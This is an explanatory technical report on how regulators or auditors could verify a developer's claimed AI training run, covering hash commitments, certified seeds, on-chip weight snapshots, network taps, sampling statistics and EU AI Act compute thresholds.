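# Checking a developer's chip logs against a claimed AI training run: interactive protocols, their cost and their limits

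## What the check has to establish

Verifying AI training means checking, from outside, a developer's account of which code and data it used to make a model and how much computation that took. The developer is called the Prover because it has to show that its records are true. The Verifier checks them, and could be a regulator, an auditor or another state. It works from records made during training, some of them written by the AI chips, and repeats or tests only a small part of the run. Nobody does this routinely yet. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concluded that states could eventually verify each other's compliance in such ways, but that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies.

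Suppose a developer reports that it trained a model with $8\times10^{24}$ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications of numbers with a fractional part), and that a rule imposes extra duties above $10^{25}$. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, gives the speed of an Nvidia H100 chip as $10^{15}$ operations a second. At that rate, the reported run would take about 93,000 chip-days, or 1,000 chips running for three months. The developer hands over three months of logs from 1,000 chips, which matches the reported total.

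The Verifier could not conclude from the logs alone that the chips ran the declared program, because the developer could have falsified the logs. It also could not conclude that this run produced the model now on sale. The run may have started from weights trained in an earlier, unreported run, and the developer may own another 1,000 chips that do not appear in any log.

### Training steps, checkpoints and shards

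A neural network's behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its weights, and training adjusts them in steps. In one step the chips take a small batch of data and compute the model's outputs on it (the forward pass). They measure the error with a loss function, work out how the error would change if each weight changed slightly (the backward pass), and move every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. The rule for that move is the optimiser. Common optimisers such as Adam keep running averages from past steps, so the result also depends on this optimiser state. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, write the whole step as a function:

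$$(\theta_{i+1}, s_{i+1}) = f(\theta_i, s_i, d_i)$$

Here $\theta_i$ stands for the weights before step $i$, $s_i$ for the optimiser state and $d_i$ for the batch. A large run applies $f$ thousands or millions of times. Anyone who has the code and the three inputs can repeat step $i$ without repeating the steps before it. If the starting point is right, a false result means that at least one step in the record is false. Most methods for checking a run rely on these two facts.

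Developers save the weights and optimiser state at intervals, mainly so they can resume after a crash. Each saved copy is a checkpoint, and the stretch of training between two neighbouring checkpoints is a segment. The training transcript consists of the code, settings, random seeds, data in order, and checkpoints.

Large models do not fit in one chip's memory, so developers split the weights into shards of millions or billions of values, put one on each chip, and have the chips exchange results during training. A snapshot of one chip's memory captures only a shard, and the Verifier can learn nothing from it until the Prover supplies a transcript of the whole model that accounts for that shard.

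### Hashes, commitments and Merkle roots

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often of 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one. A Prover that publishes the hash of a checkpoint has made a commitment: it can keep the file private for now, but it cannot later present a different file in its place. (Where outsiders might guess the data, the Prover adds a random string before hashing. Otherwise they could hash their guesses and compare.)

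A run may leave a million records. The Prover hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains, the Merkle root. To show later that a given record was among the million, the Prover reveals it with the 20 neighbouring hashes (640 bytes) on its path to the root, and the Verifier recomputes the root. A Verifier that holds only the 32-byte root can therefore issue a challenge, which is a demand for any one record, and know that the Prover fixed that record's contents before the challenge came.

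A Prover can commit to a forged record. Commitment still helps the Verifier, because the Prover has to complete the record before it learns which part it will have to justify.

### Faithfulness, uniqueness and coverage

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets two conditions for a transcript. Faithfulness means that the declared code and data produce the declared results. The simplest way to violate it is to invent checkpoints and hope the Verifier cannot retrain enough segments to notice. Uniqueness means that the Prover cannot feasibly construct a different transcript that would also pass, even with a great deal of time.

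Coverage requires the logs to account for all the relevant computation, including any outside the transcript. Baker and colleagues treat it as a separate goal and divide it into accounting for the use of known data centres and ruling out hidden ones.

A record can meet two of these requirements and still mislead. For example, a developer could train one model with $1.6\times10^{25}$ operations but report two runs of $8\times10^{24}$, the second "initialised" with the weights at which the first stopped. The record is faithful because every segment reproduces, and it meets the coverage requirement because it includes every chip-hour. Uniqueness fails because the same checkpoints are consistent with both a single run above the threshold and two runs below it. Shavit describes this trick and would require every run to start from weights that a known pseudorandom generator produces from a short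 seed. The Verifier can then regenerate the starting weights and check whether they match.

Coverage can also fail undetected. A developer might submit an honest transcript of the smaller run, then keep training the same model on chips outside the logs. No test of the transcript can detect this, because nothing in the transcript is false. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the usual answer, compute accounting, in which the declared workloads must add up to the data centre's capacity. This works only if the Verifier knows about the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes recording a cluster's network traffic, places undeclared hardware outside its scope.

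### Shavit's definition

Shavit put the requirements on a transcript into a formal definition, the proof of training transcript. Write the transcript as $T=\{M,D,W\}$, where $M$ holds the settings, random seed and loss function, $D$ the batches in order and $W$ the checkpoints. Let $W_t$ be the weights that the real run produced. A protocol consists of rules $R$, which the Prover follows while it trains and reports, and a test $V$, which the Verifier applies. It has to satisfy three conditions:

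- The Verifier accepts honest transcripts with high probability: $\Pr[V(T,W_t)=\text{accept}]>1-\delta_1$ for some small $\delta_1$.
- The test takes at most time $J$ (the protocol is "$J$-efficient").
- No algorithm $A$ that runs in less than time $F$ can turn the true transcript into a forgery that passes with probability above $1-\delta_2$: there is no such $A$ with $\Pr[V(A(T),W_t)=\text{accept}]>1-\delta_2$ (the protocol is "$F$-hard").

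A forgery here is a transcript that differs from the true one by at least a set number of inserted or deleted data points, or by at least a set distance in the settings. Smaller falsifications don't count as forgeries. Choi and colleagues accept the same limit, and say that an efficient test will almost certainly miss a change to a few data points. This matters little for a rule about total computation, which a developer can break only with large changes, but a great deal for a rule that bans a particular document from the training data.

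This definition assumes a strong forger, who knows the true transcript from carrying out the run and may use more compute on the forgery than the run did. A useful protocol therefore needs $J$ far below the compute used in the run and $F$ far above it. Shavit started from an earlier problem, proof-of-learning, which assumes a weaker forger who has obtained a finished model, wants to pass as its author, and will use less compute than training it took.

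Read literally with a small $\delta_2$, the last condition excludes only forgeries that succeed nearly every time, so it would allow one that succeeds half the time. A regulator would want the stronger requirement that Choi and colleagues use in their related definition for training data, where the Verifier must reject every feasible forgery with probability at least $1-\delta_2$, and $\delta_2$ is well below one half.

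Shavit defined what the check has to establish but left it to future work to construct a protocol that provably establishes it. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still rated proofs of learning and proofs of training as needing research and development.

### Interactive proofs, audits and disputes

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) defines an interactive proof, in the strict computer science sense, as a protocol in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a statement is true. The idea dates from 1985. Such a protocol guarantees completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement with high probability. Soundness means that no prover, whatever its strategy, has more than a small probability of convincing the verifier of a false one. Soundness comes from the verifier's random challenges,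 which the prover cannot foresee.

Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in training, is a simple example. A prover claims that $AB=C$ for three $n \times n$ matrices. The verifier draws a random vector $r$ of zeros and ones, computes $A(Br)$ and $Cr$, and compares the two. This takes on the order of $n^2$ operations, while ordinary matrix multiplication takes about $n^3$. If any entry of $C$ is wrong, the comparison fails with probability at least one half, so twenty independent draws leave less than one chance in a million of missing the error. A verifier that instead recomputed one random entry of $C$ would find a single wrong entry with probability $1/n^2$. Re-running a few randomly chosen training steps is a check of this weaker kind, which finds widespread cheating but usually misses a single false step.

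Zero-knowledge proofs, which establish a statement and reveal nothing else, come closest to the strict standard. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) surveys systems that prove that each update ran correctly on committed data and weights, and that can combine the proofs of all the steps into one certificate. Many such systems are technically "arguments", which are sound only against provers that cannot break the underlying cryptography. In practice, this limitation matters less than which statement the proof covers. One method in the survey certifies that a committed checkpoint reaches a claimed objective value on inputs that an auditor picks, and the work required does not grow with the number of training steps. A Verifier enforcing a compute threshold learns nothing from this certificate about how long the training took. If a Prover proves only a sample of its steps, the conclusion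 about the whole run remains statistical, even though the proof is strict for the sampled steps.

Methods that re-run samples are statistical audits. In *SciCheck* (2026) and *ReplayAudit* (2026), the trainer commits to its records, the verifier then picks segments or steps at random, and a re-run shows whether they reproduce. *OVIG* (2026) also replays intervals of a declared run, but leaves attacks on the optimiser state out of scope. Choi and colleagues call their tests heuristic and not provably robust. Liu and Sharma prove completeness and soundness for a chained record with random replays. Their bound on successful cheating depends on the number of false updates, so their method is still an audit, but with a proved error rate. Their fast implementation assumes that the trainer cannot forge or take apart the obfuscated program that signs the records.

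The name is also extended to dispute procedures, in which two parties that disagree about a result narrow their disagreement to one step, and a referee repeats that step. The referee has little to compute, but the outcome is reliable only if at least one party is honest and has done the whole computation. A regulator without a large cluster would have to find such a party.

### Why the Verifier samples

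The brute-force alternative is to repeat the whole training run. Choi and colleagues point out that a government doing this regularly would have to spend as much on computation as all AI developers combined, whereas their own tests can add as little as 1.3% to a run's computation. Repeating the run also requires the complete data, settings and weights, which developers guard as trade secrets.

Rounding also adds noise. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the sum. With three significant digits, $(100+0.4)+0.4$ gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, while $100+(0.4+0.4)$ gives 101. Chips that work in parallel do not always add in the same order, and over many steps the tiny differences grow until two honest runs end with different weights. Engineers can remove this noise, but it takes extra work. *OPEN-1B* (2026), from the company Gensyn, describes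 a language model whose makers fixed the order of every such operation, so that anyone can replay a single step on ordinary hardware and get the same bits. If the order is not fixed, the Verifier has to allow a tolerance, and a cheating developer can try to keep false results within it.

Even a perfect re-run would settle only faithfulness. The two-run trick passes it, and so does the honest transcript with a hidden continuation.

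Sampling takes less work but leaves the Prover some chance of escaping detection. Whether that chance is acceptable depends on the Prover. Shavit and Choi et al. both assume a covert adversary, a term from cryptography for a party that cheats only if it expects not to be caught. Suppose this party gains $G$ if its cheating goes undetected and loses $L$ if it is caught, which happens with probability $q$. Cheating then has a positive expected gain only if $(1-q)G>qL$. At $q=0.9$, the figure Shavit uses for planning, any $L$ above $G/9$ is enough to deter cheating, while at $q=0.1$, $L$ has to exceed $9G$. Refusing to answer challenges must also count against the Prover, as it does in financial audits, because otherwise a Prover about to be caught would stop cooperating.

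The assumption is least likely to hold for a state that expects a decisive advantage from one model. Such a state may not care what an audit finds after the training has ended, and then no penalty in the formula would be large enough to deter it.

### Who would use such checks

Researchers are the main users of these checks so far. Liu and Sharma, for example, run a public leaderboard for training runs that carry their certificates. Treaty verification is still a proposal. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight schemes for international agreements on AI. Four set compute thresholds, with outright bans starting anywhere from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ operations.

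Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act sets a compute threshold. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain in *Training Compute Thresholds* that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", so its provider must evaluate it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, which gives the law as of 27 July 2026, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will. The Commission can also designate a model that it discovers by other means. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update of the threshold but that the Commission had not committed to one.

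The amendments of July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), however, the duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their providers since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also evaluate models and restrict their access to the market. On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information, which covered safety and security, copyright, and summaries of training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

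The provider still supplies the compute figure. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) notes that providers may estimate it from hardware use or from the model's architecture, within an error margin of 30%. An honest report of $8\times10^{24}$ operations could therefore belong to a run of $1.04\times10^{25}$, just over the $10^{25}$ threshold. To guard against dishonest reports, Erben and colleagues suggest comparing estimates from different methods. They concede that this comparison cannot detect fraud, and even two sound methods can differ by a factor of two. They write that direct verification would require the authority or a trusted third party to have access to the hardware.

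## What must be recorded and sealed during training

The Verifier arrives after the run and can test only what the Prover recorded while training. The Prover therefore has to plan its records before training starts:

| When | Record | What the Verifier can later ask |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Hashes of the code, settings and data | Does this program or document match the one declared? |
| At the first step | A seed computed from the data | Do the starting weights and data order follow from it? |
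| At random moments | Hash of one chip's weight shard | Which run produced this shard? |
| At every step (optional) | Short fingerprints of weights, optimiser state and batch | Which data went into step $i$? |
| At intervals | Merkle root of a full checkpoint | Does re-running this segment give the next checkpoint? |
| Continuously | Hashes and times of network traffic | What computation caused this traffic? |

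Developers already save checkpoints, and researchers have measured the cost of step-by-step records on small models. The chip snapshots and network taps are proposals.

### Code, settings and data

The settings in a training transcript must include everything that affects the numerical results. Choi and colleagues list the choice of model, optimiser, loss function and random seeds, and possibly details of the software and hardware. Source code alone doesn't fully specify the computation, because the compiler decides how the chips carry out each operation. Liu and Sharma therefore extract the compiled program for one training step from JAX or PyTorch, the two common software libraries for training. The compiled program has no hidden state that could change the result of a later replay.

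The Prover hashes these items and hands over the root hash. Shavit suggests that the chips' firmware (their built-in control software) could also log this hash at the start of training, which would prove that every later entry in the same chip log came after the commitment. When the Prover commits, it doesn't know what weights the run will pass through or when a chip will record them, so it can't prepare a false plan that leads to the recorded values.

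If the commitment also fixes the batch schedule, the Verifier can work out before training begins which data belong to any part of the run. *OVIG* uses this arrangement, so the trainer's only remaining choice is whether to follow the declared path.

### The certified seed

Suppose a Prover has trained a model on forbidden data and wants to pass it off as the product of a harmless dataset. It needs a training run on harmless data that ends at the same weights. Choi and colleagues describe two known ways to construct one. The Prover can choose "random" starting weights that are already close to the final weights, because statistical tests of randomness are too loose to exclude this. It can also choose the data based on the current weights. By adding slight noise to the examples, or just reordering them, it can make a training step move the weights in a direction of its choice. Every step in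 such a transcript re-runs correctly, but other transcripts can end at the same weights.

Their remedy takes both choices away from the Prover. Let $d_1,\dots,d_a$ be the items of the dataset in some initial order, and let $H$ be a public hash function. The Prover hashes each item, which gives $c_j=H(d_j)$, and picks a 32-bit number $s_{rand}$. It then joins the item hashes and $s_{rand}$ end to end (written $\|$) and hashes the result to get the seed:

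$$s = H(c_1\,\|\,c_2\,\|\,\dots\,\|\,c_a\,\|\,s_{rand})$$

Two public pseudorandom generators, programs that expand a short seed into a long random-looking sequence, then use the seed $s$ to produce the starting weights $W_0=G_r(s)$ and the data order $S=G_p(s)$. An honest developer can use the number $s_{rand}$ to repeat an experiment with a different seed.

The Prover now has to fix every item before it can learn the starting weights or the order. It therefore doesn't yet know what the weights will be when training reaches a given item, which it would need to know to build an item that pushes them in a chosen direction. The Verifier can recompute $s$ from the item hashes without access to the items, then run both generators and compare the results with the transcript.

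A toy version shows how one change spreads. Suppose four items have the three-digit hashes 314, 159, 265 and 358, and $s_{rand}=7$. A simple calculation replaces the outer hash. It starts from zero and, for each of the four hashes and then $s_{rand}$, multiplies the running total by 31, adds the number, and keeps the remainder after division by 997. This gives the seed 758. Starting from the seed, the generator repeatedly multiplies by 121, adds 567 and keeps the last three digits. Its first four outputs are sorting keys for the items, and the next two, divided by 1,000, are starting weights. Now suppose the Prover edits one character of the second item, changing its hash from 159 to 602.

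| | Original data | Second item edited |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 758 | 882 |
| Sorting keys for items 1 to 4 | 285, 052, 859, 506 | 289, 536, 423, 750 |
| Order of training | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 1, 3, 2, 4 |
| First two starting weights | 0.793, 0.520 | 0.317, 0.924 |

The edit moved every item to a new position and replaced both weights. Training from there follows a different path from the first step, so the checkpoints of the original run no longer fit the edited dataset. (The toy rule is easy to run backwards, and anyone could solve for an item hash that gives a desired seed. With a cryptographic hash the Prover can only guess and check.)

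A Prover can't obtain one particular order of a large dataset by trying different values of the seed $s_{rand}$. Even 13 items have 6.2 billion possible orders, more than the 4.3 billion possible seeds. But the Prover could find an order that merely suits it. For example, about one seed in 100 million puts four given documents in the last 1% of the data, and the Prover has billions of seeds to try. The Verifier could prevent this search by supplying $s_{rand}$ after the Prover has committed to the dataset.

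When data arrive in large batches, the Prover can compute a new seed for each batch. The method fails for reinforcement learning because the model generates its own training data during the run, so there is no complete dataset to hash at the start. Choi and colleagues leave this case open, and Shavit finds no obvious way to extend pre-run commitments to it. The Prover can still fix each batch's contents by sealing it as it arrives, but may have chosen those contents knowing the current weights.

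The Verifier also can't use the seed to detect a second dataset. A Prover could prepare two datasets properly, alternate between them and report only one. The Verifier would have to re-run affected segments to notice.

### Weight snapshots on the chip

Commitments made before the run describe only a plan, and Shavit's weight snapshots connect that plan to the work of particular chips. At every clock cycle, the firmware has a small probability of interrupting the chip. When it does, it copies the chip's weight shard $\omega$ to storage that the Prover controls, computes the hash $h=H(\omega)$, and lets the chip continue. The firmware can keep $h$ in on-chip memory that nothing else can write to, which suits a data centre without outside connections. Alternatively, the chip can sign $h$, send it to a server the Verifier trusts, and wait for a receipt before resuming work.

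If the Prover knew the snapshot schedule, it could load a harmless model's weights just before each snapshot and restore the real ones afterwards. Taking snapshots at random times prevents this. A Prover could also leave decoy weights in the region that the firmware copies and train with weights stored elsewhere, so the firmware must copy the region that holds the weights used in training. Finding that region is difficult because different training programs store the weights in different places.

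Shavit offers two solutions. In the first, the firmware logs the memory region that supposedly holds the weights, together with the compiled code running on the chip. The Verifier later matches that code to the Prover's source code and works out where the code put the weights. In the second, which is stricter, a trusted server examines and signs the code in advance, and the firmware blocks unsigned code, much as Apple controls which apps an iPhone will run.

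Neither solution covers chips that do other work. A data centre may use the same chips to run climate models, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way for the firmware to distinguish such a job from training. Until there is one, some chips must be exempt, and the snapshots can show only that no forbidden training took place on the monitored chips.

Shavit's calculations assume 0.1 snapshots per chip per day. At that rate, a three-month run on 1,000 chips would produce about 9,000 snapshots, and the chance that a given chip records none in 30 days is $e^{-3}$, or 5%. Each snapshot may hold up all the chips working on the same model. With 1,000 chips, this would happen every 14 minutes, which hardly matters. With 100,000 chips, it would happen every 9 seconds, and if each interruption lasted a tenth of a second, the run would lose more than 1% of its time. Larger clusters therefore need a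 lower rate per chip.

To account for a snapshot, the Prover names the run and the training step and opens the last checkpoint before that step. Re-running from the checkpoint should reproduce the shard, but if rounding noise changes even one digit, the hash of the re-run shard will differ completely from $h$. The Prover therefore has to keep the shard itself. The Verifier first confirms that the stored copy hashes to $h$, then checks that its values match the re-run ones within a tolerance.

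To support a false transcript, a Prover would need a second valid run that produces the recorded shard. Shavit thinks it plausible that constructing one would be very hard. A shard holds millions of values or more, so even with each value rounded to a single bit there are more than $2^{1,000,000}$ possible shards. The simplest false explanation is that the shard was the random starting point of a run, but this fails if a certified seed determines the starting weights.

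The Prover might also keep the recorded shard and invent the rest of the model around it. Shavit argues that this is about as hard as forging a whole transcript, provided the shard contains weights from more than one layer, because the invented layers would need a believable training history in which they also pass the right signals to the real layers. He presents this as an intuition and does not prove it.

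Snapshots also require the Prover to keep a transcript of every run, however small, that the Verifier might sample on the monitored chips. Without a matching transcript, the Verifier can't tell whether a shard came from a student project or a frontier model.

### Sealing every step

A snapshot captures one chip at one moment. Liu and Sharma instead make the training program write a signed record at every step. Each record contains fingerprints of the weights and hashes of the optimiser state from before and after the step, plus a hash of the batch. It also depends on the previous record, so nobody can remove or insert a record unnoticed. The weights and optimiser state at the end of one step must match those at the start of the next.

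Hashing all the weights at every step would be slow, so the program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, narrow matrix and hashes the much smaller product. Liu and Sharma prove that a change to the weights that leaves this product intact must alter many values, which makes cheating easier to detect with random replays.

In tests on models of up to 2.02 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. These figures come from runs on two H100 chips in which the system replayed 1% of the steps. The Verifier can use the chain to check whether a given text was in the training data and to confirm that a text was absent.

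*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that seals intermediate results as well as weights during fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). To keep pace with training, it cuts each large array of numbers into chunks, hashes the chunks in parallel on the AI chip, and then hashes the list of results on an ordinary processor. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, this added 11–36% to training time across several models. For a model with 14 billion parameters, the system stored 179–304 GB per 2,048 training samples, or roughly 90–150 TB per million samples. Cryptographic proofs of sampled steps need similarly detailed commitments for each layer.

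Shavit expects developers to accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%, and both systems have overheads close to or above 20%. Neither measurement comes from a large cluster. Liu and Sharma found the lowest overhead when the chips spent much of their time exchanging data, because the system could copy during those waits.

### Network taps

A network tap records traffic from outside the chips, so it doesn't depend on their firmware. Baker and colleagues see taps as a way to monitor chips already in use. On-chip logging offers the fullest view, but owners may have to replace insecure chips to use it.

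The most detailed design is in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published in April 2026. The design puts a device on the lines between a data centre and the outside world, at a point where the data centre has already decrypted incoming traffic. The device overwrites the parts of each packet's header that could carry a hidden message, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry one either. It hashes the packets' contents in groups and sends only the hashes to the Verifier.

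A passive splitter on that fibre gives the Prover a copy of the hashes, so it can confirm that nothing else leaks out, and both sides can note when each hash arrives. The Prover stores the traffic itself. (Protecting such a recorder against tampering is a separate problem.)

The paper gives an example of a later challenge in which each hash covers a group of 150 packets. A language model sends one customer a reply of 120 packets and another a reply of 70. The first hash covers the whole first reply and 30 packets of the second, and the other 40 packets go into the next group. If the Verifier challenges the first hash, the Prover submits both prompts and both replies, with their positions, to a secure facility. The facility runs the model again, rebuilds the 150 packets and compares their hash with the recorded one.

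Small groups leave the facility little to recompute per challenge but require storing more hashes. Very small groups also expose the contents. The paper estimates that one chip with the speed of a Bitcoin-mining machine could guess any plausible text of fewer than seven tokens (words or pieces of words) from its hash within a month. Groups of 100 packets would remove this danger.

The only measurement so far comes from a Python simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second. The paper's example cluster of 100,000 chips sends out 40 gigabytes a second, about 8,000 times as much. The paper calculates that twelve hashing circuits on a programmable chip costing about $4,000 could process 51 gigabytes a second. It also estimates, on deliberately wasteful assumptions, that the Prover would have to store 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million, which is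 less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The paper calls for a hardware demonstration and estimates that it would take a small team of engineers a few months.

This design is for data centres that answer customers' requests. During a training run, a tap in the same place would capture the data and code going in and the finished weights coming out, but nothing in between. Recording the training itself requires taps on the network between servers, which are left to later work. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, expects captured evidence to identify each forward pass, the hardware it ran on and when it ran.

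*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) also relies on observing traffic between servers, which it combines with Merkle commitments made in real time. It lists taps that can keep up with full network speed as an open problem. In November 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reported no known published design that commits to a model's numbers as they cross the network.

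Even a perfect tap between servers would miss the traffic inside them. A typical AI server holds eight chips joined by fast links, and developers usually keep the heaviest exchanges on those links, such as the parts of a single matrix multiplication. The tap might capture only the combined weight changes that each server sends at the end of a step. The Verifier could compare those with a re-run, but a job that fits within one server would leave no traffic on the tapped links. According to Baker and colleagues, engineers also have yet to show how to tell from captured traffic that a cluster ran only the declared workload.

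### Commitment before challenge

Suppose a transcript has 1,000 segments, of which 100 are false, and the Verifier will re-run ten chosen at random. If the Prover learns which ten before it commits to the transcript, it can train those honestly and always pass. If it commits first, it passes only when none of the ten is false, which has a probability of about 35%.

The Prover also must not be able to predict which segments will be checked. Some protocols save a message by computing this choice from the commitment. That is safe when a cheating Prover has a negligible chance of passing, but in this example it would pass about one time in three. It could change an irrelevant detail, compute a new root and see which segments would be checked, and it would need three attempts on average to get only honest ones. The Verifier should therefore choose the segments at random after it receives the root.

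If the Prover worries that the Verifier will pick segments to learn secrets, they can choose the challenge segments together at random. The coin-flip protocol that the Oxford design uses to fill packet headers would work here. Each side commits to a random number, both reveal their numbers, and a fixed rule combines them, so neither side can control the result.

The Prover can commit to its checkpoints as late as just before the challenge. *OVIG* samples the intervals only after the Prover has finished training and posted the Merkle root of its checkpoints. This stops the Prover from swapping checkpoints once it knows the sample, but it can still use the whole length of the run, and its knowledge of the final weights, to prepare a false series. If the Prover instead has to send each root when it saves the checkpoint, it must commit to the early stages of a forgery before it knows how the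 real run will end.

Early commitment also prevents the Prover from adapting its records to tests it didn't expect, so the Verifier can benefit from keeping some tests secret. Shavit compares this to the International Atomic Energy Agency's practice of not disclosing all its methods for detecting nuclear activity.

The Prover must keep the original data for as long as the Verifier may issue challenges. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes an arrangement in which the Verifier holds only signed hashes and the Prover holds the data they were computed from. Deleting the data therefore has to count as a refusal to answer.

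### Checkpoint size and spacing

Checkpoints take up most of the storage. Take a model with 405 billion parameters, trained with the Adam optimiser in a common format. For each parameter, the checkpoint holds 2 bytes for the weight used in calculations, 4 for a more precise master copy, and 4 for each of Adam's two running averages:

$$405\times10^{9}\times(2+4+4+4)\ \text{bytes}=5.67\times10^{12}\ \text{bytes}\approx5.7\ \text{TB}$$

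A hundred checkpoints therefore take about 570 TB. The Prover could save a seventh of this by leaving out the 2-byte weights, which it can recover by rounding the master copy, but it must keep the running averages because the next step needs them. The other records take much less space. Ten trillion tokens of training text, at 4 bytes each, take 40 TB. If 1,000 chips share the model without duplication, the copies behind 9,000 weight snapshots take about 7 TB.

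More frequent checkpoints need more storage, but each segment then takes less computation to re-run. The table below assumes a run of $8\times10^{24}$ operations, or 93,000 chip-days, and the Oxford paper's price of €500 for a 28 TB drive. It counts only the bare drives needed for one copy.

| Checkpoints | Storage | Cost of drives | Re-running one segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 113 TB | €2,000 | 4,600 chip-days |
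| 100 | 567 TB | €10,000 | 930 chip-days |
| 1,000 | 5,670 TB | €100,000 | 93 chip-days |
| 10,000 | 56,700 TB | €1 million | 9 chip-days |

Saving checkpoints more often reduces the computation needed to check a run. Suppose a Prover falsified one continuous tenth of the run and the Verifier re-ran ten sampled segments. The Verifier would be about equally likely to catch it with 100 checkpoints as with 1,000, but the re-runs would take 10% of the original computation with 100 checkpoints and only 1% with 1,000. Rounding noise also grows less over shorter segments, so the Verifier can set a tighter tolerance. Choi and colleagues saved only 18 checkpoints in their main experiment, one every 1,000 steps, but their model had just 124 million parameters.

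They also require at least two checkpoints for each pass through the data. With only one, every item would fall in the same segment, and the Verifier couldn't test whether the Prover had followed the certified order.

The Prover can seal more states than it stores. A hash takes 32 bytes, so hashes of the full state after each of a million steps would fit in 32 MB, although computing them takes time. The Prover might save only every thousandth state. If the Verifier asks about a step in between, the Prover reruns training from the last checkpoint saved before that step and produces the missing state, which must match the hash from the original run. This works only if training is bit-exact, meaning that a rerun gives exactly the same bits.

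Choi and colleagues suggest a variant for a Verifier with little hardware. The Verifier chooses a segment, and the Prover retrains it on its own cluster and reports more closely spaced checkpoints. The Verifier then picks a shorter segment between two of these checkpoints, and they repeat the process until the segment is short enough for the Verifier to re-run. If the Prover sealed no hashes during the original run, it makes these new checkpoints after learning which segment the Verifier suspects.

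## How many chips and log entries to sample

Once the Prover has sealed its records, the Verifier has to decide how many of them to open. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the items is false, and that opening a false item always exposes it. A random pick misses with probability $1-f$, so $k$ independent picks all miss with probability

$$(1-f)^k$$

To catch the Prover with probability $p$, the Verifier has to bring this down to $1-p$, which takes

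$$k \ge \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-f)} \approx \frac{1}{f}\ln\frac{1}{1-p}$$

The approximation replaces $\ln(1-f)$ with $-f$, which is accurate when $f$ is small. For 90% detection the logarithm on the right is 2.3, so the Verifier needs about $2.3/f$ picks.

### Segments and single numbers

If 1% of the segments are false, 230 picks give 90% detection, because $0.99^{230}$ is just under 0.1. The total number of segments doesn't appear in the formula, so 230 picks are enough for ten thousand segments or ten million. Frequent checkpoints therefore reduce the computation needed for checking. When the run of $8\times10^{24}$ operations is cut into 10,000 segments, 230 re-runs take about 2,100 chip-days, or 2.3% of the original computation.

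In a run of only 1,000 segments, independent picks would sometimes repeat a segment. If the Verifier avoids repeats, 205 picks are enough to find at least one of the ten false segments with 90% probability, but those picks cover about a fifth of the run.

Now suppose that only one of 1,000 segments is false. If the Verifier checks $k$ segments at random without repeats, it finds the false one with probability $k/1000$, so it needs to check 900 segments for a 90% chance of detection. This would save only a tenth of the computation needed to repeat the whole run.

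The items can also be much smaller than segments. Each training step produces large tensors (arrays of numbers, such as the product of two matrices), and the Verifier can recompute individual entries. If 1% of a tensor's entries are false, 4,605 picks all miss with a probability of about $10^{-20}$. (The approximate formula gives 4,605, and the exact one 4,583.) A Verifier would want a probability this small when the protocol computes the picks from the Prover's own commitment, because a cheating Prover could keep trying new commitments until the picks all missed. That would take about $10^{20}$ attempts.

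In a tensor of 100 million entries, 4,605 picks cover less than 0.005% of the data and would almost certainly miss a single false entry. Multiplying by a random vector, as in the matrix check described earlier, finds such an entry far more reliably because every entry affects the result.

### Why rare falsehoods escape

| Share of items false | Picks for 90% detection | Picks for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|
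| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 1% | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 4,603 |
| 0.0001% | 2.3 million | 4.6 million |

The table assumes that there are far more items than picks. Raising the chance of detection from 90% to 99% doubles the number of picks needed, but finding falsehoods that are ten times rarer takes ten times as many. The Prover knows this, so it will falsify as few items as it can.

The minimum number of segments a Prover must falsify depends on the rule it is breaking. A Prover that used forbidden data throughout training has to falsify most of its segments, so re-running a handful will expose it. A Prover that wants to hide a small set of documents can put them all in one segment, which would hold ten billion tokens in a run on ten trillion tokens with 1,000 segments.

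A single false segment can also hide a large amount of computation. Suppose the Prover trains honestly for 500 segments, replaces the next checkpoint with one from a longer, unreported run, and then trains honestly to the end. Only the segment containing the jump fails when the Verifier re-runs it, although the jump may hide more computation than the Prover reported for all the other segments. Re-running ten segments chosen at random from 1,000 would catch the jump 1% of the time. Verifiers therefore combine random re-runs with tests that take little enough computation to run on every segment.

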